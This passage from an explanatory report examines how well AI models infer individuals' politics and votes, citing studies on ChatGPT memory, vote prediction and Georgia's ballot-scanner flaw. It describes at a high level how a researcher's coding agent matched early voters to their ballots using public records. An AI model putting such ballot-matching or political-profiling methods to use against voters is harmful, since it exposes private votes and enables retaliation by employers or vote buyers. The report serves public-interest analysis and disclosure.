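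GPT-5 scored 76 percent on guessing gender, the best of the six models, but only 25 percent on party. A more capable model may not help much if a handful of ads contains little evidence of a person's politics.

The models' clearest advantage was cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash processed 100 sessions in 138 seconds for about 18 cents. A person needed about two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. The model was 52 times faster and 223 times cheaper, but most of its guesses about party were wrong.

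The study's publicity makes a stronger claim. UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) lists political preferences among the traits that AI can assess from ads alone, and says its accuracy often matches or exceeds human judgement. For party, that is true mainly because people also guessed badly. The claim fits gender and age better. From full histories, Gemini got gender right about 75 percent of the time, and its age guesses were off by less than one age bracket on average. Religion wasn't one of the six traits the study tested.

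### ChatGPT's memory before an election

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that these conversations routinely contain sensitive details that may together reveal more than users expect. ChatGPT can also use earlier conversations to answer a new question, even if the user never asked it to remember anything.

Princeton researchers tested how this memory affects political answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) covers 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterm elections, the users asked ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts. One question asked whom to vote for in the Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. The users had told the researchers which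 party they favoured, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT.

Each user asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on. Each setting needed repeats because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. If two memory-off answers about tariffs differ by half a point, then a half-point gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer may not be an effect of memory.

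Turning memory on moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If answers to Democrats and Republicans otherwise followed the same bell curve, their averages would be 0.2 standard deviations apart. Someone who read a single answer could then guess the user's party correctly about 54 percent of the time.

The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Answers with memory were also 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the post quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), written for Nieman Lab. The researchers describe all of these results as preliminary.

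The shift suggests that ChatGPT had picked up something about its users' politics, but the audit is only indirect evidence of inference, because it measured the answers and did not have ChatGPT name anyone's party. One user might have mentioned months earlier that she was canvassing for the Democrats, so ChatGPT would not have needed to infer her party. Another might have mentioned that he was a teacher. ChatGPT could then have written more about school funding without inferring his party, and the judges could have read that as a Democratic slant.

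ChatGPT could also have identified a user's party with confidence and still given everyone nearly the same answer, so a small shift doesn't show that it had little information about the user. The memory-off answers weren't fully anonymous. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a later posting of the analysis by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that models often have access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. If ChatGPT used those details in both settings, the comparison would understate how much it adapts its answers to the user.

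A chatbot's memory of a user can also slant its answers without any inference. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models questions about the midterms, keeping the search results fixed and varying a stored note about the user. When the note identified the user as a Republican, the models cited sources further to the right. They did the same when the note recorded only that the user distrusted mainstream media. The models may have inferred conservative politics from this, or they may only have avoided outlets that such a user would dislike.

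### Asking the model for its guess

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda's scripted users asked for the guess directly, after stating their opinions on one issue. The scale ran from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). After conversations about abortion, the six systems gave these average placements:

| System | Strongly conservative | Moderately conservative | Undecided | Moderately liberal | Strongly liberal | Chats with a number |
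|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.33 | 3.07 | 5.00 | 5.97 | 8.44 | 73 of 250 |
| Claude | 3.83 | 4.17 | 6.62 | 6.67 | 7.93 | 80 of 250 |
| Grok | 0.06 | 2.12 | 5.00 | 5.22 | 9.78 | 248 of 250 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 | 3.21 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 9.93 | 167 of 250 |
| Mistral | 3.10 | 4.05 | 6.10 | 6.45 | 7.97 | 128 of 250 |
| Gemma | 0.00 | 1.80 | 5.00 | 5.12 | 9.98 | 124 of 250 |

Every system scored strong conservatives well below strong liberals. Moderate liberals were harder to place, and every system except GPT scored them within half a point of undecided users.

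The averages cover only the chats in which the system gave a number, and most systems often didn't. GPT gave one in 207 of 250 conversations about Catalan independence but in only 4 of 250 about climate change.

Because these users had stated their opinions, the task only required a model to link opinions that usually go together. The scripted users also had no other opinions for the systems to get wrong, whereas a real person who opposes abortion might also want much higher taxes on the rich.

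After the placement, the users in the abortion conversations asked about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned before. Timoneda found that only Grok's answers shifted toward the side that the user's views on abortion implied, and the shift was no longer statistically significant when only one of the two AI judges' scores was used. GPT's answers barely changed, although it had placed many of the same users fairly well. A system can evidently infer someone's politics without changing its answers, so the small shift in the Princeton audit is weak evidence of how much ChatGPT had inferred about users' politics.

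Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found that ChatGPT's answers on other subjects changed with the political opinions it was given. They gave it conservative or liberal opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other topics. Answers for the conservative persona used "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the liberal one used "democracy" and "global" more often. The test was small and relied mainly on the researchers' own reading of the answers. Repeating the opinions up to ten times didn't make ChatGPT store them in its memory, but discussing the reasons behind one did.

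In the test closest to everyday use, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students, who had not set out to reveal their politics, sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects such as coursework, recipes, travel and personal finance. GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then each read the conversations and wrote a paragraph of up to 100 words describing each student's politics.

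Of the students, 27 (71 percent) rated GPT's description as somewhat or very accurate, and 17 (45 percent) said the same of Claude's. The models often declined to guess, typically when the chats contained nothing about politics, so Claude wasn't necessarily wrong about the other students.

These ratings are weaker evidence than a match with a declared party. People tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Many students would probably agree that they "care about fairness but want practical solutions". A stricter test would be to also show each student a description of someone else and ask which was theirs.

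Still, the ratings seem to have some validity. Jain and colleagues also had the models explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's chat history. The history brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model had described those views accurately. The gain was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, although the same students rated both the descriptions and the explanations.

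Some of the students' chats touched on geopolitics and political leaders, so the models may have had explicit political remarks to use. To settle how much the rest of a chat history reveals, researchers could remove every political remark from real conversations, as Lee and colleagues tried to do with forum posts, and compare the model's guess with the party the user had declared. No one seems to have run this experiment.

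## How close does a guess about party come to knowing a vote?

A program that guesses party correctly 80 percent of the time, roughly as well as GPT-4o did with Reddit users, still leaves a lot of doubt about how a person votes. Some of its guesses are wrong, and some people whose party it guesses correctly vote for another party or don't vote. Researchers have also used language models to predict individual votes directly. The predictions were very accurate for committed American partisans, little better than a coin toss for independents, and poor in countries with many parties.

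### From a party to a vote

A hypothetical group has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, all of whom vote. A program labels 80 percent of each side correctly, and 95 percent of each side votes for its own party. Of every 100 people the program labels Republican, 80 are Republicans, and 76 of those vote Republican. The other 20 are Democrats, one of whom also votes Republican. A person with the Republican label therefore has a 77 percent chance of voting Republican.

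Information theory measures the remaining doubt in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If one of two outcomes has probability p, the uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Before the program runs, the probability p of guessing a person's vote correctly is 0.5, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the program's label raises p to 0.77, the uncertainty falls by about 0.22 bits, to 0.78. The label looks more useful when measured by errors, because someone who relies on it will guess 23 votes in 100 wrong instead of 50.

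The 95 percent loyalty rate was an assumption. In a March 2026 poll of 2,659 registered voters, reported by Columbia Gorge News (2026), roughly 85 percent of each party's voters chose their own party's candidate. At that rate, the chance that the guessed party matches the vote falls from 77 to 71 percent, and the label removes 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the vote. This calculation assumes that the other 15 percent all vote for the opposing party, though many were probably undecided. If none of them voted for the opposing party, the chance would be 68 percent.

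| Accuracy about party | Party loyalty | Chance that a "Republican" votes Republican | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 77% | 0.22 bits |
| 80% | 85% | 71% | 0.13 bits |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 0.39 bits |

The last two rows show what someone would learn by knowing each person's party for certain.

Which loyalty rate is more realistic depends on whether the person votes. After the 2024 election, Pew Research Center surveyed 8,942 citizens and used commercial voter files to check whether they had voted, but relied on their own reports of which candidate they chose (Catholic News Agency, 2025). According to The Daily Beast, Pew found that 85 percent of Donald Trump's 2020 voters chose him again and about 11 percent didn't vote, while 79 percent of Joe Biden's voters chose Kamala Harris and 15 percent didn't vote. Among those who voted in 2024,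 about 95 percent of Trump's 2020 voters and 93 percent of Biden's stayed with their side.

These figures track people's previous vote rather than their party, but they suggest that 95 percent is about right for people who vote. Nobody knows for certain before an election who will vote. If staying at home counts as a choice, a perfect record of everyone's last ballot would have predicted only about four in five of these people's choices in 2024.

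### Looking for a small minority

The same program does much worse when it looks for a small group. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them support a certain party. The program correctly labels 80 of them as supporters, but it also labels 20 percent of the other 900, or 180 people, as supporters. Only 80 of its 260 labels, or 31 percent, are right.

An employee with the label is still about three times as likely to support the party as one picked at random, and only 20 of the 740 people without the label support it. But the firm can't treat the 260 names as a list of supporters. To find the same 80 supporters and be right about nine in ten of the people it labels, the program could wrongly label only about 9 of the 900 others, which would mean cutting its error rate on them from 20 percent to 1 percent.

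### Asking a model for the vote itself

The best-known early test used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned each respondent's answers to the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, into a short first-person description covering up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. The description ended with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete it with each candidate's name. They counted any probability above 50 percent as a predicted vote.

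The predictions matched the reported votes of 85 percent of respondents in 2012, 87 percent in 2016 and 89 percent in 2020. The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Independents who lean to a party | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither | 59% | 62% | 53% |

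GPT-3 had a large advantage because the researchers gave it each person's party and ideology, which a snooper with only restaurant reviews would have to infer. When the researchers removed items from the descriptions one or two at a time, party was more useful than ideology. The high scores therefore mostly show that Americans who state a party usually vote for it, which political scientists already knew.

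### Accurate totals and accurate individuals

As with Gemini's estimates of religious shares in India, a model's total can be accurate even if many of its guesses about individuals are wrong. GPT-3 showed that the reverse can also happen. As its predictions about individuals improved from one election to the next, its estimate of the Republican share of the sample got worse:

| Election | Individual votes matched | Republican share reported | GPT-3's estimate |
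|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85% | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 87% | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 89% | 41.2% | 47.2% |

The most impressive recent results are estimates of vote totals. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) polled Americans before the 2024 presidential election without asking them any questions. The system searched X, formerly Twitter, for people posting about the candidates or trending topics, and GPT-4o discarded accounts that didn't seem to belong to individual Americans. GPT-4o then read each remaining user's recent posts and profile, inferred traits such as age, income and 2020 vote, and picked the person's most likely choice in 2024. A statistical model adjusted the results to match each state's population.

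The final poll, based on about 1,050 users, predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada. But copying the 2020 map would have got 45 right, because only six states changed sides between 2020 and 2024, and the statistical model also used each state's past results. Its estimate of the gap between the two main candidates was typically off by about 3 points in the seven closest states and by 7.3 points across all the contests.

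Cerina scored the poll against election results and other polls, not against the users' own votes, so the number of states it got right doesn't show how often GPT-4o was right about a particular person. Some of the poll's errors suggest that GPT-4o misread people who were unusual for their group. Other polls showed Hispanic voters moving about 19 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while PoSSUM found a shift of only 1 point. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o classified some right-leaning Hispanic users as white because they didn't fit its stereotype of Hispanic voters.

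A study of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election has the same limit. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models descriptions of 3,880 survey respondents. Each description included ten facts, such as age, education, district, income and interest in politics, but not party or political opinions. The models estimated how likely each person was to vote and to choose each party, and the researchers added up these probabilities to estimate the parties' shares. The best models' estimates were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average, similar to a good pre-election poll.

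The models had probably seen the result in training. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the outcome directly, its answer was off by only half a point on average, so describing 3,880 people to a model produced a less accurate total than asking for it. The descriptions did help show which kinds of people the models associated with each party. Neruda and colleagues don't claim that the individual predictions were accurate, and they cite tests in which models matched only 30 to 40 percent of individual survey answers.

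Someone who wants only totals may not need to simulate individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked a model directly what share of a group would give each answer to a question about a political issue. This was more accurate and much cheaper than having the model play respondents one at a time.

### More parties, harder guesses

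A random guess is right half the time in a two-party race but only one time in eight when there are eight options. Supporters of neighboring parties also resemble each other, so a model may correctly infer that someone is on the left without being able to distinguish a Social Democrat from a Green.

In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) used models to predict how individual Germans said they had voted in 2017. The eight options included a small party and not voting. The models had each person's age, education, income, religiosity, left-right position and views on immigration, and in some tests the party the person identified with. When the researchers trained models only on students, only on residents of one eastern state or only on unemployed people, even the best often had a macro F1 below 0.6. GPT-4o, which they used without further training,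 predicted too many votes for parties at the extremes and rarely predicted that someone hadn't voted.

Stated party was again the most useful clue, so a snooper who has to guess it lacks the best evidence. In a logistic regression trained on a large sample, scrambling the party answers lowered accuracy by about 31 percentage points, around four times as much as scrambling age, the next most useful clue.

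People's policy views don't reliably reveal their vote either. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them. In just over a third of cases, Gemini recommended the party the person reported voting for. This was advice rather than prediction, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. But a snooper who used the recommendations to guess how these people voted would have been wrong about most of them.

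Many of Gemini's choices fell on the expected side of politics. Atkinson and Saproza compared them with a formula that picks the party closest to the voter on the three issues. Gemini and the formula agreed for just under 70 percent of people, and most disagreements were between parties on the same side. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the sample, though only about 15 percent had voted for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the center-right or the liberals. An employer trying only to identify AfD voters would therefore wrongly flag many people.

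### The voters who are hardest to predict

In a CNN poll from May, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 47 percent of Americans called themselves independents, 27 percent Democrats and 26 percent Republicans. Most independents lean towards one party, which makes them easier to predict than the label suggests. Cygnal (2026), a polling firm that works for campaigns, found that leaners behave like "soft partisans". In the March poll, 773 of the 2,659 respondents were independents, but only 330, about one in eight of the whole sample, refused to name a side. GPT-3 did little better than chance with people like these, even when its prompt described their ideology and background.

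Late deciders pose a different problem, because in the summer they have no settled choice for a model to infer. In July 2026, 14 percent of registered voters weren't sure which party's candidate they would choose for the House of Representatives, according to Pew Research Center's *Midterm voting preferences by race and ethnicity, age, and other demographics* (2026). Voters can also change their choice without changing their views. Neruda and colleagues cite a Czech panel study which estimated that some 370,000 people switched from one opposition coalition to another late in the 2021 campaign, to back the stronger challenger to the prime minister. A model that correctly inferred their earlier choice from their posts would have predicted their votes incorrectly.

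Defectors keep their party but vote against its candidate, like the Democratic nurse who planned to vote for a Republican governor. A program that correctly identifies her party and predicts her vote from it will get her vote wrong. Giving the program more of her writing may not help unless she mentions the candidate.

It might still be possible to find people who disagree with their side on a particular issue. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazilian volunteers who chose between pairs of proposals from the two main presidential candidates' programs. Language models trained on some of these choices generally predicted the rest better than a rule that people always prefer their own side's proposals. But the volunteers were choosing policies, not candidates, and they had stated many of their preferences outright, which is better evidence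 than a snooper would usually have.

These groups affect the result out of proportion to their size. Suppose a district has 480 people certain to vote Democratic, 480 certain to vote Republican and 40 who could go either way. A program that identifies all the partisans and guesses at random for the rest will be right for about 980 of the 1,000 voters, but it can't predict who will win. A campaign that wants to change minds, or a vote buyer who doesn't want to pay for votes he would get anyway, needs to identify the 40.

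A model could help find undecided voters by flagging people whose politics it predicts with low confidence. But low confidence can mean that a person is undecided or only that her writing reveals little about her politics. Someone trying to keep opponents away from the polls has an easier task, because the targets are firm partisans, whom models predict best. Holtdirk and colleagues list such demobilisation campaigns among the possible misuses of their methods.

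### What campaigns could already buy

American campaigns could look up the party of many voters long before language models could guess it. Voter files show who voted and, in the 30 or so states with party registration, the party of anyone who registered with one. Some other states, such as Texas and Georgia, don't register voters by party but do record which party's primary they voted in. These records may be out of date, and some people register with the locally dominant party so that they can vote in its primary.

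Data firms fill the gaps with scores. A firm typically asks a sample of people which party they support, looks for patterns linking their answers to information in the file, such as age, neighborhood, voting history and purchases, and applies those patterns to everyone else. A score of 80 out of 100 might mean that about 80 percent of people with a similar record support the Democrats. These scores are guesses too, and they cover many people who have never written anything political online.

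Demographics alone are much weaker evidence of a vote than a guess about party. In ABC News' *National Exit Poll* for the 2022 House elections, men favored Republicans by 56 to 42 percent, and women favored Democrats by 53 to 45. Someone who guessed every vote from sex alone would have been right about 54 percent of the time. Using race instead would have raised that to about 61 percent, because Black voters chose Democrats by 86 to 13 while other groups were more divided. In the imaginary group of loyal partisans, the program that was 80 percent accurate about party got 77 percent of votes right.

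No one seems to have published a comparison of language models and commercial party scores for the same people. Such a test would need people's writing, their voter-file records and a trustworthy report of their votes. Without one, there is little basis for saying that a model's guess from someone's posts is more accurate than the score a campaign can already buy.

### What language models add

For an American who has registered with a party, a model's guess probably adds little to what is already in the voter file. The guess is more useful for people with no registered party, especially if it draws on evidence that the file lacks. If someone has a 60 percent chance of being a Republican based on the file, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If a program that is right 80 percent of the time then labels that person a Republican, the odds increase fourfold to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. Assuming 95 percent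 of each party's supporters vote for its candidate, the chance of a Republican vote is about 82 percent. The gain would be smaller if the program had only inferred from the person's posts the same age and neighborhood that were already in the file.

When both learned from the same large, representative sample, ordinary classifiers predicted German votes about as well as the language models that Holtdirk and colleagues trained. The language models usually did better with small samples of students or of people from one state, probably because they had already learned something about German politics. With the smallest sample, which was of unemployed people, GPT-4o did slightly better than all the trained models. Language models are therefore most useful to an organisation that can't afford a large survey.

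Reading people's posts is also cheap. Cerina paid X $100 for every 10,000 posts and downloaded about 20 recent posts from each user who talked about politics and 40 from each other user. At roughly 20 to 40 cents a person, the posts of 1,000 employees would cost $200 to $400, plus the model's fees. The employer would first have to find their accounts, and many employees would have no account or would post nothing useful. Cerina found that some users gave no hint of their politics even in 40 posts.

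Language models could add the most outside the United States, because few other countries have anything like the American voter file. An employer in Prague or Berlin can't buy a list of local voters with a party score beside each name, but may be able to read what workers post. But many of these countries have several major parties, which makes individual votes harder to guess. The Czech and German studies used survey answers that respondents gave voluntarily, so they don't show how well a model would do with posts alone.

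## Can AI match a named voter to an actual ballot?

AI can match named voters to their ballots in Georgia. In the summer of 2026, a Princeton researcher used a $20 AI coding tool and public records to match most early voters in two places to the ballots they had cast in the May primary. A flaw in the state's ballot scanners made it possible to recover the order of the ballots, and the tool matched that order to records of who voted when, without guessing anyone's politics. Because such a match reveals the actual vote, independents and people who vote against their party have no more protection than loyal partisans.

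### Why ballots become public records

A scanner that reads a paper ballot saves a cast-vote record, which lists the choices on that ballot without the voter's name. Anyone with all the records can add up the votes and check the official count. Since the 2020 election, growing numbers of Americans have requested them for "citizen audits". *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) found that officials disagree about how to respond. Alaska, Georgia and Maryland release the records, while Indiana, Missouri and South Carolina have refused requests. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, warns that the risk to privacy is greatest where precincts are small and the records include write-in votes.

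A ballot can be traceable without a name on it. Each ballot's record usually shows the precinct, the ballot style (the set of contests the voter was eligible for) and whether the person voted by mail or in person. The public voter file contains the same facts about each named voter. If only one person in a precinct voted by mail, the precinct's only mail ballot is theirs. Voting order would be another clue, so scanners shuffle the records.

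### A shuffle that anyone could undo

Georgia's voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot that they feed into a scanner. Dominion Voting Systems, since renamed Liberty Vote, made the equipment. Its scanners label each ballot's record with a number that looks random. In 2022, researchers at the University of Michigan and Auburn University found that the numbers followed a fixed rule, so anyone who knew it could put the records back in the order the ballots were scanned. The flaw doesn't let anyone change a vote.

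Dominion released an update that fixed the flaw, and a certified version was available from March 2023. But *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the paper by the flaw's discoverers, found that some places kept publishing vulnerable records. Georgia was especially exposed because it uses the system statewide and its open-records law makes the key documents available. Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting, a nonpartisan group that studies election technology, called this a "perfect storm" in the Associated Press report *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026).

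Georgia officials estimated that an update would cost $15 million, and the legislature never funded it. In June 2026, lawmakers postponed a decision on the whole voting system until 2028 (Groves, 2026, *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028*).

### Springer's test

Max Springer studies AI at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and had never worked in security. In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026), he describes giving the published research to a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs, runs them and fixes its own errors. He asked whether the flaw could be used in Georgia. Within a couple of hours he had a working program and a list of the other records he would need. The agent never refused or raised a concern.

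Springer began with two public files, the cast-vote records and the list of people who voted early. In 114 of the 139 counties he examined, the agent recovered the order of 1.52 million in-person ballots, or 98.9 percent of those cast there.

The ballots had no names on them, but their order showed which day each was cast, and the early-voting list showed which day each person voted. The agent could sort both ballots and voters into small groups by day, precinct, party and ballot type. If three Democrats were in the same group, the agent could tell which three ballots were theirs, but not which ballot belonged to which voter. About 1 percent of the early in-person voters were alone in their group, so the agent could match each of them to a single ballot.

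The 1 percent figure covers only matched ballots, so the number of exposed votes is probably higher. If all three of those Democrats chose the same candidate for governor, anyone can tell how each of them voted in that race without matching any ballots. Some of the 1 percent would be exposed even if nobody could recover the order, such as a woman who was the only Democrat in her precinct to vote early.

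To tell apart voters in the same group, Springer obtained scanner logs and check-in records for two places. In Heard County, one of the state's smallest, the agent matched most of the 650 early in-person voters to a specific ballot, and matched the rest except for a possible swap with one other voter. He reports the same pattern for 1,860 early voters at Ball Ground, a busy voting site in Cherokee County. AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, reported that more than 2,200 people in total were identified "with fair certainty", which would be about 88 percent of the early voters in the two places.

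When two neighbors in the line could have cast each other's ballots, that uncertainty hides only the choices on which the ballots differ. If both ballots have the same choice for senator, that choice is exposed for both voters.

Georgia already records which party's ballot each person takes in a primary, so the matches added only which of that party's candidates the person chose. Matching from the two files alone should be harder in a general election, when voters aren't divided by party and the groups are larger. But a successful match would reveal whether someone voted for the Democrat or the Republican.

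### How sure were the matches?

Springer writes that in some counties he can determine the ballot of every voter at the vote centers. His own results for Heard County fall a little short of that. A reader who commented on his post raised a more serious objection. People check in and scan their ballots in slightly different orders, because some take longer to vote. If the tenth person to check in leaves without scanning a ballot, the eleventh may be matched with the twelfth person's ballot, and the voters after them may be mismatched in the same way. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office told the AJC that pairing a voter with a ballot took a fair amount of guessing.

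An error like that would often be noticeable, because a Democrat would eventually be matched to a Republican ballot. The matches still needed to be checked against the truth, and Springer's published counts don't include such a check.

In a newspaper column, *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures*, Glover (2026), a Georgia law student, reports that a stranger correctly named every candidate Glover had chosen in the May primary. The check took place in the fall, with Glover's written consent. Getting a whole ballot right by luck is unlikely, so this is good evidence that the method can work. It doesn't give an error rate, because failed attempts on other people might not have been published. Testing the method on a few hundred volunteers willing to have their ballots checked would provide one.

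### Votes that results reveal without a flaw

Even when the scanners work properly, a unanimous result exposes how everyone in the group voted. Kuriwaki and colleagues call this vote revelation, and they worked out how it depends on the size of the group. Suppose N people choose between two candidates and each has a 70 percent chance of choosing the leader. The expected number of people whose vote the results reveal is:

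E = N × (0.7^N + 0.3^N)

The part in brackets is the chance that everyone agrees. With one voter, E is 1 because there is no one to disagree. E falls to 0.85 with five voters, 0.28 with ten, and less than 0.02 with 20, so small groups account for nearly all the exposure.

The study then counted actual cases in Maricopa County, Arizona, where about 2.1 million people voted in 2020:

| How officials report results | Voters with at least one vote revealed | Share of voters |
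|---|---|---|
| By precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| By precinct and voting method (the county's practice) | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Ballot by ballot | 3,492 | 0.17% |

These are worst-case counts. The ballot had about 60 contests, and the study counted a person as exposed if the results revealed her choice in any one of them, even a minor local race. Provisional ballots, which officials give to people whose names they can't find in the precinct's register, made up 0.3 percent of all ballots but nearly half of those with a revealed vote.

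Results can also make a person's vote nearly certain without proving it. If 19 of the 20 mail voters in a precinct chose Trump, each of the 20 has a 95 percent chance of having voted for him. That is stronger evidence than the imaginary party-guessing program's 77 percent. The one Biden voter can be certain how the other 19 voted.

Researchers used records New York City had published to identify the choices of 378 of the about one million voters in its 2021 mayoral primary, The Fulcrum reported. They blamed the exposure on mistakes by the city's election board.

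The Maricopa figures suggest that publishing anonymous ballots is fairly safe, but only if nobody can tell when each ballot was cast. Kuriwaki and colleagues deliberately left time stamps out of their analysis. Georgia's flaw revealed much the same information as time stamps would, so the state can't rely on the low Maricopa figures.

### What the AI contributed

In 2022, a skilled programmer with the same records could have done what the coding agent did. The agent didn't discover the flaw, and it had no special access to voting machines. But it finished in hours, and Springer estimates that turning a security paper into working code used to take a trained programmer weeks or months.

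That saving undermined Georgia officials' main reason for not worrying about the flaw, which they had mostly dismissed as too convoluted for anyone to exploit, according to the AJC. J. Alex Halderman, one of the Michigan researchers who found the flaw, told the Associated Press that Springer's test was "a bit of a wake-up call".

Springer has a doctorate in applied mathematics, so his success is weak evidence of what an ordinary person could do. Jeanne Dufort, who chairs a county Democratic committee, is a better example. She says she has no technical training but used AI and public records to match voters in one rural county to their primary ballots in a few hours. However, she was familiar with Georgia's election records and gave this account as a plaintiff in a lawsuit about them.

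The records and the flaw determined how many people could be identified. Without the check-in records, the agent could match about 1 percent of early voters, and without the flaw it would have matched even fewer. A better AI model couldn't have made up for the missing evidence. Political knowledge made no difference either, because the method didn't depend on what Democrats or Republicans tend to say. Political inference, by contrast, needs no faulty scanner and can cover people who voted by mail or haven't voted yet, but it is often wrong.

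### Georgia's response

In July 2026, the secretary of state's office told counties to remove some of the data Springer had used. Under later guidance, counties would pass certain records requests to the state, which would black out the revealing information and withhold some documents. Sterling said the instructions should make matching impossible. He also argued that mail ballots would be easier to exploit for anyone who wanted to buy or coerce votes. That may be true if the voter cooperates or the coercer can watch, but matching a voter to a ballot doesn't require either.

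The office also hired a vendor to scramble the records again before releasing them, which Halderman considered necessary. Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, had explained years earlier in *DVSorder Website* (2023) that even thorough redaction protects only against the public, and that the original records remain vulnerable to insiders and data breaches until officials update the scanners. Redaction also cannot recall copies that are already out. The stranger identified Glover's May ballot at the end of October, three months after the first instructions.

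In August Salleigh Grubbs, a Republican member of the State Election Board, proposed a rule requiring the update before the November midterms. The secretary of state's lawyers replied that there was neither time nor money, and the board voted the rule down, partly because some members doubted that they had the power to impose it. Sara Tindall Ghazal, who voted against it, pointed out that revealing how someone voted is a felony. That may deter people from publishing a vote, but an employer who learned how a worker voted could act on it without telling anybody.

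By the end of September, board member Carolyn Roddy was calling it "irresponsible" to keep voting on machines with known vulnerabilities, according to WGAU's *Georgia election board approves push for voting machine updates before midterms* (2026). On 1 October, WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026) reported that a divided board had voted for the update and planned to invite federal agencies to help if the secretary of state didn't comply. Three days later two members, including Grubbs, said the board's executive director had written to the Justice and Homeland Security departments without their approval, according to Huseman's *Georgia election board director allegedly goes rogue, asks feds to crack down* (2026).

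On 1 October, the board also considered a low-tech alternative from the state and national Republican parties, which wanted poll workers to collect the paper ballots and shuffle them before scanning. The order of the records would then no longer match the order of the voters. Two Republican board members criticised the plan, and the board didn't take it up, according to Thanawala (2026), *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan*.

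On 13 November, after the election, Dufort and two other voters asked a judge to stop VotingWorks, which helps Georgia audit its results, from accepting traceable records from the counties. Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), an account by one of the plaintiffs, acknowledges that VotingWorks says it removes a ballot identifier before the files reach its server, but the plaintiffs argue that this often isn't enough. They also say that the secretary of state's guidance is unenforceable and conflicts with rules that require counties to release the records.

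Marilyn Marks, the coalition's director and another of the plaintiffs, wants the state to stop creating traceable records. As a stopgap, she proposed that precincts collect ballots in locked boxes and send them to a central office to be shuffled and scanned. In a comment on Springer's post, David Jefferson instead suggested changing the software so that scanners store ballots sorted by their contents, with all the votes for the first candidate ahead of all the votes for the second, and likewise for the other contests. The same set of ballots would then produce the same list whatever order people voted in, so the list would not reveal that order. Neither idea would protect the only Democrat to vote early in her precinct. To protect her, officials would have to combine her ballot with those of a larger group before publishing it, which would make the count slightly harder for outsiders to check.

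## Does accurate guessing weaken the protection of the secret ballot?

Accurate guessing makes it easier to punish people for their politics, a kind of punishment that the secret ballot partly prevented. It does much less to help anyone control how people vote. A boss who guesses that a worker supports the other party can fire her for it, but he can't use the guess to make her vote his way, because he would have made the same guess whatever she did in the booth. But where records show who voted, a party can use guesses to pick out likely opponents and pay or threaten them to stay at home.

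### A belief is enough to punish someone

Someone who wants to punish political opponents doesn't need proof of how they voted. A foreman choosing whom to lay off can act on a hunch, and a guess that is right 80 percent of the time is better than most hunches. In 1896, when American employers could no longer see ballots, some targeted workers for what they said about politics. A language model would let employers today do the same using years of old posts.

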